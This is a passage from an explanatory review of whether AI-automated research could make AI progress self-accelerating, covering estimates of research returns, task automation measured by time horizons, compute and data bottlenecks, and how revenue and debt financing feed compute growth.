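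They then adjust for what these figures leave out. Separate improvements, such as better training and faster running of the finished model, multiply, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two, because a model that can do new kinds of work is worth more than one that does existing work more efficiently. These adjustments help produce the range of 1 to 4, and holding compute fixed lowers it to between 0.5 and 2. The adjustments change r by more than most of the central estimates differ from each other, so the final range depends heavily on judgement.

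Several of the central estimates are close to 1.2, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because they are not all independent. Researchers at Epoch AI made the estimates for chess, image recognition and language models, and Davidson and Houlden built on the evidence from image recognition. An error in that evidence would affect several rows of the table. The estimates make an r above 1 quite plausible while compute is growing, but they do not settle whether r would stay above 1 if compute stopped growing.

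Most of these estimates also track the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, which is slightly different from what the loop requires. The number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run a model. Ho and Whitfill note that their condition holds exactly for inference efficiency. For training efficiency, it holds only if a model trained with twice the effective compute does as much research as two copies of the old model.

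### More researchers or better ones

That equivalence between quality and numbers is doubtful. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the same objection about human researchers: the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

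Tadepalli therefore replaces the single measure of AI progress with two. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Unlike in ordinary usage, a model that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, not more capable. Quality and quantity can still substitute for each other within a task, but no amount of efficient work on easy tasks can substitute for doing a hard one.

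Suppose a lab has 100 human researchers and enough inference compute to do the work of 300 more, but AI can do only half of the tasks. The lab assigns its people to the other half. Tadepalli's model includes a parameter for how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little on others. At the central value of that parameter, the lab produces as much as 315 researchers would without AI.

If efficiency rises tenfold and capability stays the same, AI supplies the work of 3,000 researchers, but output rises only to the equivalent of 500 because the tasks that only people can do now limit it. Even with infinite efficiency, output would not exceed about 590. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest-improving part of a process comes to dominate it.

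If AI instead becomes able to do 90 per cent of the tasks and efficiency stays the same, output rises only to 400, because the same compute has to cover many more tasks. The laboratory has the equivalent of 100 people and 300 AI researchers, so it can't do more than 400 researchers' work, however it divides the tasks. If both improvements happen together, output rises to about 2,800.

So research output has two ceilings. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the work AI can supply in researcher-equivalents, and a the share of tasks AI can do. Output can't exceed the total supply of labour, L + X. It also can't exceed L ÷ (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ)), the most the laboratory could produce with unlimited compute. Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for too little on others, and is zero if it can't do so at all.

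### The two conditions

For progress to keep accelerating, both ceilings have to rise faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose a 1 per cent advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η (eta) per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) per cent. With the same λ and β as before, and with staff and compute fixed, Tadepalli derives two conditions:

- Efficiency: λ × η > β
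- Capability: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives a return, which must be above 1 for the condition to hold. The efficiency return is r applied to inference efficiency. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The lower return eventually determines whether progress speeds up.

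In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if their share shrinks fast enough. Eth and Davidson instead assume full automation and examine what follows. One practical advantage of Tadepalli's model is that researchers can try to measure the pace of automation now.

### Is efficiency improving fast enough?

The efficiency returns are again one growth rate divided by another. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year and research staff 1.24 times, which gives returns of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed for progress to accelerate. Lowering the returns by about 6 per cent would end the acceleration in this model.

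The figure for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four measurements. The last column below shows what the efficiency returns would be if Tadepalli had used each one alone.

| Measurement | Efficiency growth per year | Weight | Efficiency returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training compute for language models of fixed quality | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
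| Training compute for image recognition of fixed quality | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Of the four measurements, the one given the most weight is the only one that concerns inference. Gundlach and colleagues estimated it in 2025 from the falling prices of open-weight models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. Their data cover few models and little more than a year and a half, and their interval for the growth rate runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. The other three measure compute directly and cover about a decade each, but they concern training.

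The figure in the last row is so low because most of the training gains between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help more at larger scale. These methods account for a factor of 2,700 out of a total of about 6,900, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. It is hard to know how much weight to give the low figure. Ignoring all scale-dependent methods is too pessimistic, because they still save compute at the scale a laboratory has already reached. But a company with fixed compute might not find new ones at the same rate.

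The result depends on how the four measurements are weighted. If they counted equally, the efficiency returns would be about 0.92 and progress would eventually slow. Without the last measurement, the returns would be about 1.26.

### Do task lengths reveal how much AI can do?

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates its growth from METR's published time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's tasks, the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 2.8 doublings a year.

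To turn time horizons into a share of tasks, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The automated share is then the share of all working hours spent on those shorter tasks. For tasks longer than four hours, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), so a larger k means fewer very long tasks. Each doubling of the horizon beyond four hours then automates the same fraction of the remaining work, which is 60 per cent at the central value of k, 1.31.

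Part of the growth in time horizons came from training models with more compute, which the software loop holds fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of it to software. The capability returns are then:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 2.8) ÷ (0.39 × 1.24) ≈ 3.5

In the denominator, 0.39 is 1 − σ and 1.24 is the growth in research staff. Tadepalli gets 3.45 without rounding the inputs. Each doubling of research effort would shrink the tasks left to people by a factor of about 2.5 and raise the ceiling those tasks set on research output about elevenfold. The actual gain in output would be much smaller unless efficiency kept up.

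The estimate of k is the weakest part of the argument. It comes from 96 tasks with measured human completion times. Only 15 are longer than four hours, and none is longer than 18.5 hours. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74 per cent of the sample's working hours, and those longer than eight hours account for 37 per cent. So extending the horizon from four hours to eight automates half of the remaining work, rather than the 60 per cent that the fitted curve implies. If Tadepalli starts the curve at one hour instead of four, the fraction falls to about 30 per cent.

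The calculation is pure extrapolation beyond 18.5 hours, and AI is already near that point. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. If many research projects take weeks or months, the share left to people could shrink much more slowly than the curve implies.

METR's tasks are also not a sample of AI research. METR chose them for testing, so they have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. It checks each task for sixteen features that make real work messy, and the average task has about three. Tadepalli compares the result with two other sets of tasks. Software developers timed the real jobs in one set, but METR had asked them to choose jobs of at most two hours. The other set covers 44 occupations, and its tasks are very different from AI research.

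The choice of a 50 per cent success rate as the cut-off should matter little, because Tadepalli's calculation uses only how fast time horizons double. Horizons for 80 per cent success are shorter but have doubled at the same rate. A bigger assumption is that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it. People may still be needed for short tasks that require good judgement long after AI can do routine work that takes days.

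The capability condition still holds if either k or σ is at its low end, but not if both are. With the other inputs at their central values, the returns fall from 3.45 to about 1.4 if k takes the lowest value in Tadepalli's range, and to about 1.3 if σ is zero. If both happen together, the returns drop below 1, to about 0.5. That combination is hard to rule out because no one has measured σ for AI research. Tadepalli takes the central value for σ from an economic model of automation.

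A rough check against one company's experience is less favourable. Anthropic's figures for research completed with only high-level human supervision imply that the share left to people fell from 99 to 74 per cent between March and August 2026, a drop of about a quarter. At the usual growth in time horizons, Tadepalli's curve implies a drop of about two-thirds over five months. With the slower rate, the calculated capability returns would be just under 1. But five months at one company is little evidence, and the figures count work that models completed with light supervision, which is a stricter test than whether they could do it. Anthropic may not give its models all the work they could do, or it may still be catching up with abilities they already had.

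### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

To test how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli draws the six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. The table gives growth in doublings per year. Its last column shows the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that knowing each input exactly would remove.

| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 1.33 | 0.61 to 2.91 | 45% |
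| Growth in research staff | 1.24 | 0.92 to 1.66 | 11% |
| Growth in time horizons | 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.4 | about 0% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Task-length exponent, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |

The efficiency condition holds in 56 per cent of the draws and the capability condition in 85 per cent. Progress keeps accelerating only when both hold, which happens in 49 per cent. In another 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition fails. The 95 per cent intervals are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns, and both include 1. The median for the capability returns is 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their central values than above them.

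The 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Different ranges or weights would change it. If the four efficiency measurements were weighted equally, fewer than half of the draws would meet the efficiency condition, so the 49 per cent would fall too. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development, and some cover different periods. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the inference figures start in April 2024.

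The comparison between the two conditions is more robust because it doesn't depend on whether either return is above or below 1. Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. Lasting acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing all five other inputs exactly would resolve only 24 per cent of the uncertainty. Within this model, better measurements of how quickly leading AI models become cheaper to run at a given level of performance would therefore reduce the uncertainty most.

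Even with such measurements, the model would leave out two things that could change the answer. An AI with better judgement than any person about which research to pursue counts only as more efficient at that task, so the model may understate how much such an AI could speed up other research tasks. The model also omits experimental compute, so every idea from an AI researcher counts towards progress even if the laboratory has no chips left to test it.

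## Can compute, data or human judgement hold the research loop back?

If AI multiplies the number of ideas for better training methods while experimental compute stays fixed, progress depends on how well extra research labour can substitute for that compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as well, applied to research labour and experimental compute instead of to tasks.

### When labour can replace compute

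Suppose a laboratory's researchers prepare 100 experiments a month, its chips can run 100, and AI then raises research labour tenfold. If every idea needs its own experiment, the laboratory prepares 1,000 experiments a month but still runs 100, so it learns no faster. In this case σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is zero. If researchers can use the extra labour to work out the results of many experiments without running them, they need fewer runs for each discovery, and σ is higher.

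More exactly, σ is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs raises compute per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. The usual formula, with equal weights for simplicity, is:

research effort = [½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × E^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

L is research labour and E is experimental compute, each relative to its starting level. The table shows how much research effort rises when compute stays fixed.

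| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, compute limits research progress no matter how much labour is added. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for the software loop to accelerate once AI can do everything a human researcher does. If σ is above 1, the earlier condition still applies, and progress accelerates when the returns to research, r, are above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must be above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that fixed compute could cut r to a third of its value, which is this case with a labour weight of one-third.

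If σ is below 1, research effort levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find, so the acceleration ends. It would continue only if the self-loop were above 1, but then a fixed team of human researchers could also have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They compare the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and the companies used so much more of it relative to staff that its share of their spending rose, as we would expect if one input can replace the other.

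Their second specification replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning test runs as large as the company's own training runs. A laboratory with 400 units of experimental compute can run four of these if a training run uses 100 units. If both figures rise tenfold, it can still run only four. Training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they could not replace them with staff. This specification gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra labour without extra experiments would achieve almost nothing.

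The two answers mostly survive changes to the sample.

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but in the last row even the raw-compute estimate falls in the range below 1, where a ceiling appears.

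The data cannot show which specification is right because they include no direct measurements of research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume, from one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that research compute was always one-third of training compute at every company. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but the second specification depends on how that number changed. The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates, but changes in the ratio over time could distort both, especially the second.

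There is also reason to doubt the raw-compute version, because the estimate of σ fell sharply when training compute was added to the regression. If that version were correct, the estimate should have stayed roughly the same. The wage data are also partly guesswork from job advertisements, and the labour studied was almost entirely human.

An experiment would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI instead of human labour to save money. Companies could spend even less by asking their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

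### How high is the ceiling?

If σ is below 1, acceleration can't last, but it could still be large for a while. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how fast software could improve with unlimited AI labour and today's compute. If compute and labour have equal weights, the limit is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the current speed. That is twice as fast if σ is 0.5, about 32 times if it is 0.83 and about 1,000 times if it is 0.91.

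Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution, between labour and capital in the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies limits between roughly 2 and 100 times the current speed. Epoch AI used a figure of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies a limit of about six times the current speed, to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle out.

Even this would allow substantial progress. Suppose β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, and research speed jumps straight to its ceiling. Software efficiency would then grow faster than before, by a shrinking margin, until it had risen by a factor equal to the square of the initial speed-up. With a sixfold speed-up, growth would return to its old rate once software was 36 times as efficient, and with a 32-fold speed-up, once it was about 1,000 times as efficient.

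Forethought thinks the manufacturing figures are too pessimistic for AI. Economists measured them where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The figures also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And over longer periods, firms reorganise production to suit the inputs they have, which fast AI workers might do in weeks. Forethought guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. These numbers rest on judgements about what abundant labour could achieve, and Forethought describes the note as rough.

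Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five AI researchers from leading companies, who sound more sceptical. They considered a 900-fold increase in research labour, with 30 copies of each employee thinking 30 times as fast. The main conclusion was that experimental compute would probably be a bottleneck. The two views are compatible. If σ is 0.83, the bottleneck is severe, but a 900-fold increase in labour still speeds up progress about tenfold.

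### Can researchers learn more from the same chips?

When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many tests on models of a given capability without adding chips. Forethought's Eth and Davidson note that past algorithmic improvements did reduce the compute that experiments needed. But the gain disappears if the laboratory has to test ideas near the scale of its largest model, because better algorithms increase the effective compute for tests and for the final run by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same.

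Much therefore depends on whether small tests predict large results, which Josephson, in a guest article for Epoch AI, calls a key crux of the debate. If a test one-thousandth the size of a full training run is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed reduction in test size raises the ceiling only once and doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To keep raising it, researchers would have to find ways to learn from smaller and smaller fractions of a full run.

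History offers some evidence that research can rely on small experiments. Forethought observes that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's total AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, in which progress depends on near-frontier experiments and nothing can replace them. It is weaker evidence against milder versions, because research staff and total compute were both growing at the time. However, many past methods help more at larger scale, so small experiments would have understated their value.

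Researchers can also choose their experiments better. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Their median guess was six times. But the gain from better choices is limited. If one experiment in ten currently produces something useful, perfect choices would yield only ten times as many useful results from the same chips.

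Researchers can get more out of each run, for example by catching bugs before launch or stopping failing runs early. These gains are limited because the necessary computing remains once the waste is gone.

Forethought's broader reply is that laboratories need only one route to progress that uses little compute, such as improving the software that lets a model use tools or having models generate better training data. The bottleneck would be weaker if one such route could produce a lot of progress on its own, but nobody has tested this yet.

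### Are AI companies short of experimental compute?

Compute was scarce in 2026. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) report in the Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* that Google cut the compute of a team under Noam Shazeer, one of its most prominent researchers, in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply.

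OpenAI reported in September that compute limits its research and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The increase coincided with heavier use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves), but the company's compute had also grown considerably, so the record doesn't show that labour was replacing compute.

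In August, for safety reasons, OpenAI restricted where its new Astra model could run, and the compute used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other uses waiting for the chips.

One Anthropic researcher told METR in an interview that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Both can be true if Anthropic can buy the compute it needs. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

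*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds on this point using a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles research labour and compute stays fixed, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute to keep up with the new ideas, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reasons to do this, and that AI would then account for less than half of its acceleration.

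Greenblatt's model has a σ of 1, so progress accelerates only if r multiplied by the weight on labour exceeds 1. A weight of 0.55 would lower Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to 1.04, just enough for acceleration. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster. That implies a weight of about 0.7 for compute and, if the weights add up to 1, 0.3 for labour, which would lower the same estimate to 0.57.

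This evidence doesn't reveal σ, because a company that could easily replace compute with labour would still want more chips and argue over who gets them. It does show that AI labour is adding to the competition for compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July announcement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If a company's total compute stopped growing, every additional AI researcher would take chips away from experiments.

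### Data

A data shortage would weaken the loop at a different point, because better algorithms would no longer produce much better models. Cunningham and colleagues cite two conflicting accounts of past algorithmic progress. In one, most of it came from learning more from the same data, which would make a shortage less of a threat. The AI researcher Beren Millidge instead attributes most of it to improvements in the data.

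If Millidge is right, some of the past gains can't happen again. Tadepalli thinks researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from web pages, which works only once. Data for the later stages of training, such as practice problems that a program can mark, should be easier to expand, and AI can help write them. The risk of a shortage is greatest where no program can mark the answers, but AI companies publish almost nothing about their spending on data, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them is close to running short.

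### Human judgement

Someone also has to decide which ideas get compute. At OpenAI in September 2026, people still set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. The company's coding agents were doing more of every kind of research work than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

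AI's research judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that its model Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. This is substantial progress on decisions that people can compare and score, but it is weaker evidence about choosing a research programme, since the better choice may take years to become clear.

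Other studies also disagree about where AI falls short. Si and colleagues found in 2025 that experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, although a high rating doesn't show that an idea would succeed when tested. Trehan and Chopra had AI attempt whole research projects in 2026 and found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

Human bottlenecks can disappear quickly once AI can do the work. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions. OpenAI expects a Baumol effect in its own research, where the tasks hardest to automate become the main limits on progress.

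### Results that are hard to check

AI should help most where it can check its own work with little compute. An AI system that tries to make a model run faster can measure the speed after every change and keep whatever works. The benefits of a new model architecture may appear only in a large training run, so checking them takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up work on inference more than work on architectures.

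The evidence fits this only in part. In the company tests they review, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but do poorly on complex debugging. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, in which agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference. Inference code is usually quick to test, so something else must make those tasks difficult, such as the size of the system the agents have to understand.

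Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence about Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers. Research that depends on vague or slow results may have sped up less, so the measured acceleration may not represent research as a whole.

### Growth spurts

If AI helps with some parts of model development and not others, progress tends to come in growth spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary steps, where the total compute needed is the sum of what each step needs. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the steps, the overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

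Suppose AI can improve a step that uses 90 units of compute but not another that uses 10. Suppose also that the improvable step has a self-loop of 0.5, and that each 1 per cent gain in overall efficiency makes AI's work on that step 1 per cent faster. The last column gives the growth rate of overall efficiency relative to its starting value.

| Halvings by AI | Improvable step | Other step | Total | Growth rate |
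|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 10 | 32.5 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 10 | 21.3 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 10 | 15.6 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 10 | 12.8 | 0.34 |

Progress accelerates at first because the improvable step makes up most of the cost. Each halving of that step's cost then saves less than the one before, and the AI loop weakens. By the fifth halving, efficiency has risen almost eightfold but is growing at only a third of its original rate, and it can never rise more than tenfold. Someone who measured only the improvable step would notice the slowdown late. After three halvings, that step is still improving 66 per cent faster than at the start, although overall progress has fallen below its original pace.

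A spurt can also end because a method has little room left to improve. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, even perfect code can only double that efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

Progress can speed up again if AI becomes able to improve the step that was slowing it down. Cunningham and the AI researcher Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, where each model can reach only to a certain height. Plentiful AI labour soon picks the apples within reach, and the next burst of discoveries has to wait for a model that can reach higher.

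## Do investment and chip production speed AI progress up or slow it down?

Fixed compute would limit the software loop, but so far AI companies have been able to buy more compute, partly with revenue from better models. *An update on AI’s most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) describes this as a loop in which "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI".

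Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies pay for most of their spending with investors' money, which investors provide because of what they expect later models to earn. A company with a promising model can therefore buy more compute before the model has many customers, but if investors lose confidence, it can lose the funding for new compute even while its revenue is growing.

### Adding money to the condition

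For a company that accumulates compute, data and better algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the eigenvalue test to a sum of three terms, one for software and two for money. Growth accelerates on its own if the sum is above 1.

In the table, ε(C→Y) means the percentage rise in Y when C rises by 1 per cent. C is AI capability and Y is the company's revenue. A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is how fast it improves. T is training compute, D is data, E is experimental compute and K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. The letter s is the self-loop's shortfall, 1 − ε(A→Ȧ).

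| Term | Loop | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Better algorithms make better AI researchers, who improve the algorithms | ε(A→C) × ε(C→Ȧ) ÷ s | 0.70 |
| Money through training | Revenue buys training compute and data, which make a better model | ε(C→Y) × [ε(T→C) + ε(D→C)] | 0.24 |
| Money through research | Revenue buys compute for experiments and AI researchers, who improve the algorithms | ε(A→C) × ε(C→Y) × [ε(E→Ȧ) + ε(K→Ȧ)] ÷ s | 0.16 |

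The software term is the AI loop divided by the amount by which the self-loop falls short of 1. It is above 1 exactly when the two loops add up to more than 1, so without the money terms the condition is the same as before. The second term doesn't involve algorithms. A company could use revenue to train bigger models, and use those models to earn more revenue, without discovering any new algorithms.

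The last column uses invented numbers. The self-loop is 0.5, so s is also 0.5. A 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency or training compute raises capability by 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in data raises it by 0.2 per cent. A 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.35 per cent and raises revenue by 0.2 per cent. Experimental compute and inference compute have elasticities of 0.3 and 0.1. The software term is then 0.7, which is too small to sustain acceleration alone, but the money terms add 0.4, for a total of 1.1.

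If customers become less willing to pay for better models, so that revenue rises by only 0.1 per cent, both money terms halve. The total falls to 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and progress eventually slows, even though AI is equally good at research in both cases.

The formula also assumes that 1 per cent more revenue lets a company add chips and data 1 per cent faster. If chips are scarce and some of the extra money goes towards higher prices, the company might add chips and data only 0.5 per cent faster, which would also reduce the total to 0.9.

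Nobody has measured the money terms well. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their calibration, mainly to keep it simple and because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

### Does a better model still earn more?

Until the autumn of 2026, revenue was growing very fast. You and Bye estimate that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. These figures extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. They also mix two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

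This growth doesn't show how strongly revenue responds to capability, because revenue also rises when more people start using existing models. You and Bye compare the 2026 boom in coding agents with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold in 2023, to $1 billion a year, and then threefold in 2024. If each new ability leads to another surge in adoption, better models will keep raising revenue. But if most of the growth comes from customers adopting abilities that models already have, it will slow once they have caught up.

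OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, after rising by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that it was about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below the company's target. Insiders said that customers had not increased their spending. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also links the slowdown to the company's newest model.

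Two months of flat revenue at one company are weak evidence about the whole loop. GPT-6.2 may not have been much better at the work customers pay for, in which case a larger improvement could still raise revenue a lot. Some customers may also have spent their money with a rival, which can use it to buy chips. But a new model does not guarantee more revenue, even for a company whose revenue has tripled in a year.

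### Borrowing against future revenue

Investors can keep the feedback loop going while revenue catches up. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion.

A company set up for the deal takes on $34.5 billion of the debt in stages, buys Google-designed AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards the interest and the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom covers most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the loans. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5 per cent interest instead of the 5.75 per cent on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely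 to be the first limit on compute growth.

The arrangement lets a company buy chips years before it could afford them from its own revenue, but it also commits the company to payments that don't fall if revenue does. If sales are disappointing, the company might have to cut research to make the payments. Broadcom's guarantee would also matter most when demand for AI was weak, and Broadcom's own chip sales would probably be low then too.

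Investors became more selective in the autumn but still provided huge amounts of capital. AI stocks fell in October after a report that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Landymore describes OpenAI as struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round after an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter. Anthropic, meanwhile, raised $81 billion in November by selling shares to the public.

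Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly as much as OpenAI's annualised revenue in November. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending has been growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If OpenAI's revenue stays flat, it can't keep that growth up for long unless investors cover a growing gap.

The large cloud companies, which own many of the data centres that AI companies rent, have less spare cash too. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money or use savings to keep building at the same rate.

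### When money cannot buy enough chips

Investment speeds up AI progress only if it can buy working compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the large cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure during the year and still fall short of demand. Some of the money pays for power contracts and leases on future data centres, which add no compute until later.

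Prices show the same shortage. The cost of renting AI chips usually falls by about 30 per cent a year, but Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it rose by 30 per cent in four months in early 2026. Higher prices encourage chipmakers to expand, but until they do, each extra dollar buys less compute.

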